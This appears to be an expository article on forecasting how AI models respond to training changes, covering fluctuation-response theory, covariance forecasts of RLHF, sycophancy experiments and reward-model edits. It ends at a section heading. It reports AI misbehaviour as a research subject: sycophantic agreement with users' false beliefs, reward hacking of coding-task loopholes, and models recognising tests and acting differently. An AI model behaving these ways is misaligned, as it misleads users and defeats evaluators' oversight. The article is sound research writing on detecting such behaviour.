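# Estimating how AI models respond to disturbances from observational data

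## What it means to measure a response without causing one

A system's response to a disturbance is the change that the disturbance causes. People usually measure it by applying the disturbance and observing the result. For some systems, they can instead record how the system varies when undisturbed and calculate from that record what a disturbance would do. Physicists developed this method for matter near thermal equilibrium, climate scientists began using it in the 1970s, and researchers now apply versions of it to AI models. Before paying to train a chatbot on changed data, for example, a developer might want to know how often it would flatter its users. The calculation requires assumptions that an experiment does not, and some of these assumptions are doubtful for AI models.

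### Disturbance, observable and response

When someone in a shower turns the tap slightly towards hot, the turn is a disturbance, a change imposed on the system from outside. The water temperature is the observable, the measured quantity of interest. The response is the part of the temperature change that the turn causes. If a neighbour finishes running a bath at the same moment, the water gets hotter for that reason too, but this extra warmth is not part of the response. For small turns, doubling the turn roughly doubles the warming. This proportional part is the linear response, and a single number describes it, the degrees of warming per degree of turn.

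The water temperature also varies when nobody touches the tap, because other people in the building use water. An observational estimate of a response uses only this kind of natural variation.

The AI example concerns sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. The observable is the share of false claims that an assistant agrees with. Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and further training pushes the assistant towards high scores while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. The disturbance is a small bonus for agreement in the score. Suppose the assistant agrees with 10% of false claims, and with 12% after training with a bonus of 0.1. The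 response is 2 percentage points, and the linear response, if the effect is proportional, is 20 points per unit of bonus. A bonus of 10 cannot add 200 points, so the effect must stop being proportional before the bonus reaches 10. The horizon is how far a disturbance can go, in size or in time, before a forecast from undisturbed data stops holding.

Such a bonus can arise without anyone intending it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI rolled back an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025, after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable.

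In symbols, let $h$ be the size of the disturbance and $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ the average of the observable $\phi$ at that size. The linear response is the slope at zero,

$$\chi=\left.\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_h}{dh}\right|_{h=0},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \langle\phi\rangle_h\approx\langle\phi\rangle_0+\chi h .$$

Physicists call $\chi$ a susceptibility; the standard example is how much a magnetic field changes a material's magnetisation. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies the term to neural networks, with a shift in the training data in place of the field. The formula uses an average because chatbots' outputs are noisy, so a single outcome is weak evidence. A fluctuation-response relation expresses $\chi$ in terms of correlations in the undisturbed system, typically as a covariance between the observable and the quantity that the disturbance acts on.

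### Seeing and doing

Most correlations do not show how one variable would respond to a change in another. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who switches it on can infer neither. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced notation to distinguish the two cases, writing $P(Y\mid X=x)$ for the distribution of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$, and $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$ for the distribution of $Y$ once someone forces $X$ to equal $x$. Forcing $X$ is an intervention, a deliberate change made to see what it causes.

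The same problem arises in chat logs. Suppose that conversations in which the user asks "are you sure?" contain more wrong answers than other conversations. Users may well ask because the answer already looked wrong, in which case the question didn't cause the error. To measure the question's effect, a researcher would insert it into randomly chosen conversations. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) shows that the observational and interventional distributions can differ by any amount, even when the intervention is arbitrarily small.

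More data may not help either. *Causal analysis, Correlation-Response, and Dynamic cavity* (Aurell and Del Ferraro, 2015) compares two arrangements of three variables. In one, B causes both A and C. In the other, A causes B and B causes C. Both can produce the same joint distribution, so no amount of undisturbed data can tell them apart. But setting B by hand changes A in the first arrangement and not in the second. If a researcher knows from outside the data which variables cause which, and has recorded every variable, the undisturbed data are always enough to calculate the effect of an intervention.

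Timing can supply some of that knowledge. *Understanding causation via correlations and linear response theory* (Baldovin, Cecconi and Vulpiani, 2020) simulates a system in which one variable, x, drives two others, y and z. As a result, y and z are correlated, but pushing y does not affect z. With a weak feedback from y to x added, a push on y reaches z after two time steps. This difference is not visible in the plain correlation between y and z, but it can be calculated from the time-lagged correlations among all three variables, assuming that the dynamics are linear and the next state depends only on the present one.

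Response also differs from predictive value, as Baldovin and colleagues illustrate with a resistor and a noisy ammeter. When the noise is large, knowing the voltage barely helps predict the next reading, but the response of the reading to the voltage equals the resistor's conductance regardless of the noise. Similarly, a feature of a prompt may predict a chatbot's behaviour poorly, yet changing that feature may still have a sizeable effect.

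### From Brownian motion to climate

Natural variation can contain information about responses because the same process can cause both. The oldest example is Brownian motion, the zigzag path of small grains in water that the botanist Robert Brown noticed in 1827. Water molecules strike a grain from all sides and make it jiggle. If someone pulls the grain through the water, collisions with the same molecules slow it down. We can therefore work out the drag by measuring the jiggling, without pulling the grain.

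Einstein's work made this exact, and the review by Marini Bettolo Marconi, Puglisi and colleagues (2008), in *Fluctuation-Dissipation*, goes through the derivation. A grain of radius $a$ in a liquid of viscosity $\eta$ and temperature $T$ spreads out with diffusion coefficient

$$D=\frac{RT}{N_A}\cdot\frac{1}{6\pi\eta a},$$

where $R$ is the gas constant and $N_A$ is Avogadro's number. The last fraction is the grain's mobility, the speed it reaches per unit of force. A physicist who knows the temperature can therefore watch an undisturbed grain, measure $D$, and calculate how fast the grain would drift under a small pull.

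Harry Nyquist explained the electrical noise in resistors along similar lines in 1928. Lars Onsager then conjectured that a system returns from a small push the same way it returns from a spontaneous fluctuation. Herbert Callen and Theodore Welton proved the general fluctuation-dissipation theorem in 1951, and Ryogo Kubo extended it into a theory of responses over time. Aurell and Del Ferraro observe that, because of this theorem, correlations alone always identify the effect of an intervention in systems at or near thermal equilibrium. Equilibrium makes this possible without the knowledge of causal arrows used in other systems.

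In 1975 the meteorologist Cecil Leith proposed applying the fluctuation-dissipation theorem to the climate. Researchers have no second Earth on which to test a change in heating, but they do have long records of natural variability. Branstator, Gritsun and Majda, in *Atmospheric sensitivity to tropical heating as determined from the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem*, write that a single response operator would also let researchers estimate the response to any pattern of heating, whereas an experiment tests one pattern at a time.

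In *A simple framework to justify linear response theory*, Hairer and Majda (2009) concede that the climate, which is driven and chaotic, is physically quite far from the theorem's classical setting, but they credit the applications that followed Leith with considerable skill. They prove that, for a broad class of systems with random noise, long-run averages change smoothly when the forcing changes slightly, so a linear response exists. The proof requires, among other things, that the effect of the system's starting state fade fast enough. Even when a linear response exists, an estimate of it from a limited record can be poor. Kirk-Davidoff (2009) describes a tendency to underestimate climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.

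### The disturbances an AI model meets

An AI model meets several kinds of disturbance, and different methods suit them.

| Disturbance | Example | Method of estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed input | Users start to attach long documents to their questions | Regression on usage logs, relating features of prompts to outcomes |
| Changed reward | The developer adds a bonus for agreement | Covariances between reward and behaviour across many sampled outputs |
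| Changed training data | The developer gives more weight to short answers | Covariances across sampled weights, meaning many slightly different settings of the model's parameters |
| A push within a conversation | A user suddenly turns hostile | Lagged correlations between one turn and later turns |
| Replacement by a new version | The developer swaps in a successor model | Replay: giving recorded conversation openings to the new model and collecting its next reply |

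Of these methods, only the regression on logs and the lagged correlations from conversations that took place anyway are fully observational. The others involve some interference. To sample outputs, a researcher has to give the model the same prompts repeatedly, though this doesn't change its training.

Sampling a network's weights does disturb the network. *Patterning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights vary around their trained values. The researcher then uses this variation to estimate how the network would respond to new data. The theory is still closely related to the physics. *Structural Inference* (2025) shows for a small language model that the susceptibility can be written in terms of the unperturbed distribution over weights, which plays the role of thermal equilibrium.

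*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that the response in this theory is a change in an average over networks near the current one, and that a real training run may not produce the same change. Wang and colleagues therefore retrain their model on the altered data and test the result.

Replay mixes the two approaches differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used at OpenAI, which takes conversations from production traffic (the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a deployed model), cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate model write the next reply. The inputs vary naturally. The change of model is a true intervention, but it happens offline, and no user receives the reply.

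### Why not simply disturb the model?

Researchers should often disturb the system and measure its response directly, and every serious test of an observational estimate does this. The most common reason to use observational data instead is expense. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) gives an experiment too expensive to perform as its example of when researchers fall back on such data. For AI models, the expense usually comes from training runs. Small disturbances add to it, because noise hides their effects unless the experimenter repeats the experiment many times. Baldovin and colleagues averaged over 100,000 simulated runs to measure the response to a push of 0.01. This was easy because their system had three variables, but it would be infeasible for a large language model that needs retraining each time.

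Experiments on a deployed model can also hurt people. A developer who wants to learn from live use whether an update encourages flattery or bad medical advice has to give some users the update.

Developers therefore test models before release on prompts they choose themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the usual test suites as mixtures of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts, selected because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are useful for finding out whether a model can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it will, since many of them resemble nothing an ordinary user would type. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so the test itself can be a disturbance.

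### The assumptions

Setting a cause at random breaks its correlation with everything that normally accompanies it. An observational estimate has to rely on assumptions instead, six of which recur.

- Small disturbance: the change is small enough for the linear response to account for most of its effect.
- Stationarity: the statistics of the process do not change over the period of observation and use. A record of last spring's users is a guide to this autumn's only if the two groups behave alike.
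- Coverage: the recorded data contain enough cases like the one the estimate is for. Causal inference calls this overlap or positivity. *A Causal Research Pipeline and Tutorial for Psychologists and Social Scientists* (2022) states it as a condition on groups of similar cases: within each group, every value of the supposed cause must have a probability above zero.
- All relevant variables recorded: the record includes everything that helps to determine what the system does next. For a chatbot this may include hidden instructions from the developer, memory of earlier sessions and the results of web searches.
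- No unmeasured confounder: a confounder is a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so makes them vary together without one causing the other. The assumption is that the record contains every such factor. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists its other names, among them ignorability, unconfoundedness and selection on observables.
- Inputs not chosen by an opponent: nobody picks inputs in order to make the estimate wrong or to exploit it. Physicists never needed this one, since molecules do not react to forecasts.

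The fourth assumption is stricter than the fifth. In a simple regression, leaving out a confounder biases the estimate, but leaving out a variable that affects only the outcome just adds scatter. Formulas that follow a system through time require more, because an unrecorded variable can carry an influence from one step to a later one.

No method needs all six equally. Covariances over sampled outputs or weights have little risk of confounding, because the researcher controls the sampling, but they depend heavily on the disturbance being small. Replay can work even when the model changes a lot, because it runs the new model in full, but it depends on the old conversations resembling the new ones. Regression on logs is the most vulnerable to confounders.

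A developer can check some of the assumptions by counting how many recorded cases resemble the one of interest, comparing the earlier and later halves of the record, or trying disturbances of several sizes to see where the forecast fails. There is no general way to test for unmeasured confounders using the record alone, because two different causal structures can produce identical data. When they do, a developer can only distinguish them with an intervention or outside knowledge of the mechanism.

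## Forecasting the effect of training from the spread of a model's outputs

If a chatbot answers the same question a thousand times, its replies will vary, and some will score higher than others under the reward its developer plans to use. Training makes the high-scoring replies more common, along with any traits they tend to have, such as headings, extra length or agreement with the user. So the developer can estimate how training will change each trait by measuring how strongly that trait correlates with the reward in samples from the current model.

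### The reweighting identity

Take a single prompt, and let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the undisturbed model gives reply $y$. Let $g(y)$ be the observable, for example 1 if the reply agrees with a false claim and 0 otherwise, and let $f(y)$ be the quantity that the disturbance acts on, for example the reward. Suppose that a disturbance of strength $h$ multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{hf(y)}$, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one:

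$$\pi_h(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{hf(y)}}{Z(h)},\qquad Z(h)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{hf(y)}.$$

The average of the observable is now

$$\langle g\rangle_h=\frac{\sum_y g(y)\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{hf(y)}}{Z(h)}.$$

Differentiating $e^{hf}$ with respect to $h$ brings down a factor of $f$. Applying the quotient rule therefore gives

$$\frac{d\langle g\rangle_h}{dh}=\langle gf\rangle_h-\langle g\rangle_h\langle f\rangle_h=\mathrm{Cov}_h(g,f),$$

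and at $h=0$ the right-hand side is the covariance of $g$ and $f$ in the undisturbed samples. This is a fluctuation-response relation. Physicists use the same formula for matter in thermal equilibrium, where each state also has an exponential weight.

The derivation also shows where the forecast will go wrong. At any strength, the slope is the covariance among replies from the model at that strength, but a forecast from undisturbed samples assumes this covariance stays at its starting value.

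Real training uses many prompts and changes how the model answers each one, but not the mix of prompts. Researchers therefore compute the covariance within each prompt and then average across prompts. Pooling all the replies would bring back confounders. For example, an easy topic might raise both reward and agreement, even if agreeing replies never earn more reward than other replies to the same prompt.

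### Why training with a KL penalty is a reweighting

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model under training the policy, which helps to keep it apart from the reward model that scores its replies. Without the penalty that RLHF includes for moving away from the starting model, a policy could drift towards any text that happens to score well, however odd. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

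$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is large when the policy often gives replies that the starting model would hardly ever give. With reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, KL-regularized training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\langle r\rangle_\pi-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

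To find the best policy, take the reweighted distribution $\pi_h$ with $f=r$ and $h=1/\beta$. Its definition implies that $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_h(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_h).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_h$. So the optimum is exactly the starting model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the strength of the disturbance is the inverse of the penalty weight.

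The same holds for an edit to the reward. If the current policy is optimal for the old reward, the optimal policy for the new reward is the current policy reweighted by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the new score minus the old. To make a forecast, a developer needs samples from the current policy and each sample's score under both rewards.

Real training takes many small steps and may stop far from the optimum. But an idealised small step also multiplies each reply's probability by an exponential of its reward, with the step size in place of $1/\beta$. In both cases, the covariance should predict the direction of the response and its relative size across behaviours. The multiplier is $1/\beta$ at the optimum and roughly the step size times the number of steps early in training.

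### A worked example

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim in 20% of its replies. Agreeing replies earn a reward of 1.0 and all others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.6 and the average of agreement times reward is 0.20, so the covariance is $0.20-0.2\times0.6=0.08$. For any yes-or-no behaviour with frequency $p$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between replies with and without the behaviour, here $0.2\times0.8\times0.5$. A thousand sampled replies would estimate the covariance with a standard error of about 0.004.

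The exact answer is also easy to calculate, because reweighting multiplies the odds of agreement, initially 1 to 4, by $e^{0.5h}$.

| Strength $h$ | Forecast rise (points) | Exact rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 40 | 55 |
| 10 | 80 | 77 |
| 20 | 160 | 80 |

The forecast is slightly low at first because $p(1-p)$ grows until half of the replies agree, which steepens the slope. The slope then flattens, and at strength 20 the forecast rise exceeds the maximum possible, 80 points.

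The undisturbed samples partly indicate when the linear forecast will become inaccurate. Differentiating the identity once more gives the curvature at $h=0$, $\langle(g-\langle g\rangle)(f-\langle f\rangle)^2\rangle_0$, which is 0.024 in the example. At strength 0.5 the second-order term is $\tfrac12\times0.5^2\times0.024=0.003$, or 0.3 points, which accounts for the difference between 4.0 and 4.3. The linear forecast is good as long as this term is small compared with the first-order term, so it will hold over only a small range of strengths for a behaviour whose covariance is close to zero.

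### Behaviours missing from the samples

If none of the sampled replies shows a behaviour, $g$ is zero for every reply, so the covariance and the forecast are also zero. This forecast is correct if the model can never produce the behaviour, because reweighting leaves a probability of zero unchanged, but it can be badly wrong if the behaviour is merely rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains the behaviour, and such replies receive 2 units more reward than the rest. A sample of 1,000 would probably include no such replies. At strength 5, the odds of the behaviour would grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and it would appear in more than two thirds of replies.

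Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the exact words, Qwen3-8B produced the quotation 0% of the time both before and after training, while Qwen2-7B rose from 3.5% to 99.9%. Two smaller models rose from 0.5% to 10% and from 0.3% to 0.7%.

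With partial credit, where replies earned more reward the closer they came to the quotation, the model that started at 0.5% reached almost 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, another model rose from 3.9% correct answers to 10% under all-or-nothing reward, and to 92% when a judge also rewarded intermediate steps. Once near misses became common, correct answers became likely too. A covariance with exact success, computed once at the start, does not capture this intermediate stage.

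Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with almost no initial probability. But in the cases that succeeded, the starting model occasionally produced the behaviour before training. A version they had trained to avoid the correct answer stayed at 0% correct even with partial credit, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. Forecasting that a behaviour will stay at zero is therefore safest when the reward is all-or-nothing and the sample is large.

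### Stronger optimisation and best-of-N selection

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia prove a version of the identity for any strength:

$$\langle g\rangle_h-\langle g\rangle_0=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\!\left(g,\,e^{hr}\right)}{Z(h)}.$$

This result follows from the definition of $\pi_h$ and still uses only undisturbed samples. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with the exponential of the reward. A second theorem covers weak optimisation. If the behaviour's covariance with the reward itself, averaged over prompts, is positive, the behaviour becomes more common at all optimisation strengths up to some positive limit, which the theorem does not give.

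These two conditions can disagree because the exponential puts great weight on the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing reply earns 1, while corrections usually earn 0 and occasionally earn much more. If 1% of corrections earn 3, agreeing replies still have a much higher average reward, so weak training increases agreement. Above a strength of about 2.25, the rare high-reward corrections outweigh the agreeing replies, and training reduces agreement. A developer with few samples might never see those corrections, so the formula is hard to use at high strength, even though it is exact.

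Developers can also use a reward without any training. In best-of-$N$ selection, the model writes $N$ replies and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the model's replies that score no higher than $y$. If there are no ties, the change is

$$\langle g\rangle_{N}-\langle g\rangle_0=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_0\!\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right).$$

Only the ranking of replies matters here, not the size of the gaps between their rewards. In the worked example, with ties broken at random, the covariance of agreement with $U$ also happens to be 0.08, so best-of-2 selection raises agreement by 16 points, to 36%. This matches a direct calculation, because the probability that neither of two replies agrees is $0.8^2=0.64$, which leaves 36%. Unlike the formula for training, this one describes the actual procedure and doesn't assume that an optimiser reached its optimum.

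The forecast can start one stage earlier, with the human ratings. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two replies' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If that model fits the raters perfectly, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement. Agreeing replies can therefore have a lower average reward even when raters favour them in nearly every comparison, if raters reject a few of them almost unanimously.

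### The sycophancy experiments

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They built prompts from factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models with between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters.

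They next applied best-of-$N$ selection to a different language model. As $N$ grew, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

This supports the sign of the forecast, but it is a fairly weak test. The same reward model both measured the gap and selected the replies, so under the theorem the result could hardly have been different, except through differences between the two language models. The instructions may also have changed the tone and confidence of the replies, and the reward models may have responded to tone. Finally, a 64–64 split doesn't measure how often the model agrees without instructions, and the size of the response depends on that rate, $p$, through $p(1-p)$.

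### A test with edited reward models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. (They are a different group from the one that wrote *Patterning in Practice*.) Reward models tend to overvalue headings, lists and length, so developers edit them, but developers normally learn whether an edit worked only after a training run. The team made controlled edits, forecast their effects on several behaviours, and then ran the training.

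They started from six parent policies, each a copy of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B after 600 steps of reinforcement learning against a reward model they call the proxy. They defined the price of a feature as the average drop in a reward model's score when that feature is deleted from a reply and every other character stays the same. They measured this for four features: headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources.

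Next they trained eight edited copies of the proxy, each with a different combination of higher and lower weights on four features. These eight of the 16 possible combinations form a fractional factorial design, a subset that still lets the researchers separate the effect of each weight from the effects of the others. A ninth copy, the placebo, was retrained on the same 5,997 pairs of replies, but with labels that reproduced the proxy's own scores. Comparing each edited copy with the placebo removes the effect of retraining itself.

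After a short warm-up against the placebo, each parent generated 16 replies to each of 200 prompts, and the team scored the replies with all the reward models. They computed every forecast from these samples and fixed the analysis plan before the runs began. They then ran 200 steps of training from each of the six parents against each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs in all.

They compared two forecasts. The covariance predictor is the within-prompt covariance of a feature with $\Delta r$. The price predictor comes from the economics of supply, and multiplies the changes in price by the covariances of the features with one another. The two agree if a reward model's score is a sum of contributions from the listed features, but the proxy's score was not such a sum. Deleting headers and bold type lowered a reply's score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by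 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49.

Reply length grew uncontrollably in two of the eight edits, one that raised the price of summaries and one that lowered the price of headers. By step 200, 48% and 30% of their replies hit the 1,024-token limit, against 2–3% under the placebo. The team excluded both edits under a rule it had set in advance. Excluding them did not improve the covariance predictor's result, which explains 82% of the change without them and 83% with them. The price predictor explains 50% without them but only 15% with them.

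The remaining six edits and four features gave 24 changes to forecast. In 20 of them, the covariance had the same sign for every parent, and all 20 went in the forecast direction by the end of training. To judge how well each predictor forecast the size of the changes, the team expressed the changes in headers, list markers and length in standard deviations, then calculated the share of the total squared change that each predictor accounted for. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast of no change scores 0%. The covariance predictor scored 82% (95% interval 80% to 88%), and the price predictor scored 50%.

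Almost all of the difference came from length, where the scores were 84% and 7%. Length was not a priced feature, but edits that rewarded headers also rewarded the long replies that contain them, and $\Delta r$ includes that effect. The price predictor did better on headers alone, with 87% against 71%. It also did better in an unplanned comparison that left out length and used a single multiplier for the four priced features. This happened because resource lists, which appeared in only 3% of replies, responded far less per unit of covariance than the other features did.

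The 82% is only partly a forecast, because the team fitted the multipliers to the results of the same runs. The covariances fixed only the directions and relative sizes in advance. One common multiplier does just as well at the end of training, which is reassuring. In a stricter test, the team kept the multipliers from the earlier runs and replaced the proxy with three real upgrades, which were reward models trained on more preference data or on a different base model. The forecast explained 66% of the change across three parents, and all seven directions that it had forecast consistently were correct. The main miss was for the upgrade based on Meta's Llama, where the policy added more than three times as many headers as forecast, although the forecast number was small.

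The results also held with GRPO, a common training algorithm that divides each reward by the spread of rewards among replies to the same prompt. Using a covariance adjusted for that division, the forecast got all 22 consistent directions right and explained 75% of the change.

A developer could not have calculated the multiplier from the training settings. The fitted values were between 41 and 49, while the optimum for the team's penalty weight implies $1/\beta=200$. In separate runs, the team increased the reward deductions for headers and lists under three penalty weights. The initial speed of the response was about the same in all three, as the theory of small steps predicts. The final response should have been four times as large at the lowest weight as at the highest, but it was only about twice as large. This suggests that the optimisation contains a hidden extra pull towards the starting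 model. In a later test, the team found that pull after increasing a deduction but not after reducing one. For now, the practical approach is to fit the multiplier on a past edit in the same training pipeline.

### Where the forecast stopped working

Most developers care less about formatting than about whether an edit makes replies better. Wang and colleagues approximated true quality with a gold reward, the average score from two stronger reward models. They call the proxy's score minus the gold reward "rent", because it is reward that a policy receives without a matching gain in quality. Rent is a property of a reply, as formatting is, so its covariance with $\Delta r$ forecasts how it will change in the same way.

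The table shows the forecasts and the changes in rent for the six edits, relative to the placebo and averaged over the parents. The forecasts are raw covariances, so only their signs and order matter.

| Prices raised (+) or lowered (−) | Forecast | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers +, lists −, summaries + | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Headers +, lists −, summaries − | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
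| Headers +, lists +, summaries + | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Headers +, lists +, summaries − | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| Headers −, lists −, summaries − | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| Headers −, lists +, summaries − | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

Over steps 20–30, the rank correlation between the forecast and actual orderings of the edits was 0.94, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. By steps 160–200 it was −0.77, and the edit that the forecast had ranked first for reducing rent had increased it most. A short trial run would have misled a developer in the same way, because the actual ranking at step 25 was nearly the reverse of the ranking at step 200.

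Six edits are few for a rank correlation, but the reversal recurred when the team equalised the spread of rewards across the reward models (1.00 early, −0.60 late) and under GRPO (0.89 early, −0.83 late). These repeats used the same six edits, so the reversal is reproducible for them but may not be typical of edits in general. The three real upgrades kept their forecast order through step 200. In a retrospective check on 13 earlier modifications of the reward, the correlation for rent was still 0.99 at step 150, though the team already knew those outcomes. For gold reward, the correlations for the same modifications were only 0.28 to 0.51.

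With the same samples, edits and runs, the horizon was at least 200 steps for formatting and length, but between 30 and 200 steps for rent. A horizon is specific to an observable and a disturbance, so a developer who has checked one forecast cannot assume that another will last as long.

The size of the first-order effect probably explains part of the difference. All six forecasts of rent were within 0.01 of zero, so a small second-order effect could change their order. For the real upgrades the forecasts were between about −0.03 and −0.07, which left more room for error. Wang and colleagues emphasise that none of the upgrades lowered the price of headers, whereas two of the edits did. After those two edits, the number of headers at first fell about as forecast, but by step 200 it had fallen two to three times as far.

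They also found rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.89 between the late rise in rent and the KL divergence that a policy had accumulated beyond the placebo. This suggests measuring the horizon by distance from the starting policy instead of by training steps. But the evidence is mixed, because in a new set of runs with equal price rises and cuts, policies again moved further after a cut, yet gold reward did not fall with distance as the team had predicted.

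Measuring the covariance again later gives the clearest evidence on the mechanism. At step 400 after the team edited the reward model to discourage formatting, the covariance of formatting with the change in reward had doubled under a strong KL penalty and changed sign under a weaker one. Under the weaker penalty, the edited reward model now encouraged formatting, relative to the placebo, on the replies the policy was writing by then. This is consistent with the reweighting identity, because the slope at each point is the covariance at that point. No quantity the team computed at the start reliably predicted how far a policy would move. They recommend tracking the KL divergence during training and recomputing the covariance at a checkpoint, which extends the forecast but requires starting the disturbance first.

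### Forecasting a whole training run

To forecast further ahead, a developer can let the frequency of the behaviour change within the forecast. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection used the replicator equation from population genetics, in which each type's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) summarises the equation as "grow what is above average" and treats it as the limit of a learning rule with very small steps. The reweighting identity has the same structure, with replies as the types and reward as the fitness.

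Suppose a fraction $p$ of replies shows a behaviour, and their rewards are on average $a$ standard deviations above those of the other replies to the same prompt. Relative to the overall mean, replies with the behaviour then have an advantage of $(1-p)a$ and the rest have $-pa$. Reflection assumes that each training batch changes a behaviour's log-weight by a constant $c$ times its frequency times its average advantage. The two log-weights then move apart by $cp(1-p)a$ each, so the log-odds $L$ of the behaviour follow

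$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2c\,a\,p(1-p).$$

A behaviour spreads if its $a$ is positive, becomes rarer if $a$ is negative, and stays at its initial frequency if $a$ is near zero. Under the pure reweighting of the worked example, log-odds rise at a constant rate however rare the behaviour is. Here, the log-odds of a behaviour at 1% move about 25 times more slowly than those of one at 50%, because few sampled replies contain it. A rare behaviour with positive $a$ can therefore look harmless for a long time and then spread quickly.

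The company measured $p$ and $a$ from a few dozen groups of scored replies before reinforcement learning began. It fitted $c$ once, on a single completed run, and reused it for the others. Treating the reward itself as the observable gives a second equation, in which average reward rises at a rate of $c$ times the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in the components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler predictor, the best score the starting model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46.

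This test is at a far larger scale than the experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, but it is looser because a correlation does not penalise forecasts that are all too high or too low by the same factor. The 318 runs also concern gains in reward. For unwanted behaviours, Reflection reports that the equation predicted whether each would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and that it used such forecasts to curb formulaic structure and needless formatting. It gives no count of correct and incorrect predictions, and there was no placebo.

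A forecast from the starting model can miss a lot about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes and recorded the step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach that point sooner. The order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate all changed the timing considerably, even when the starting model was the same.

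Their alternative is a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At every simulated step it draws attempts from these probabilities and updates them, and what happens on one problem can affect the others. Deng and colleagues fitted the update rule on ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast eight new training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. Their predicted median step for each set-up differed from the observed median by 11% on average, and the rank correlation across set-ups was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, at 24% and 0.67, because runs of the same set-up vary so much. Since the update rule was fitted to runs in which the disturbance had already taken place, the simulator's forecasts are not observational estimates.

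## Predicting the effect of new training data from sampled weights

A developer who plans to add legal text to a model's training data has no reward to score sampled replies with, so the covariances in the previous section don't apply directly. But the same mathematics works for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a researcher makes many slightly altered copies of a trained network. Some will predict legal text better than others. If the better predictors also tend to differ from the rest in some other way, training on more legal text should change the network in that way too.

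### The susceptibility formula

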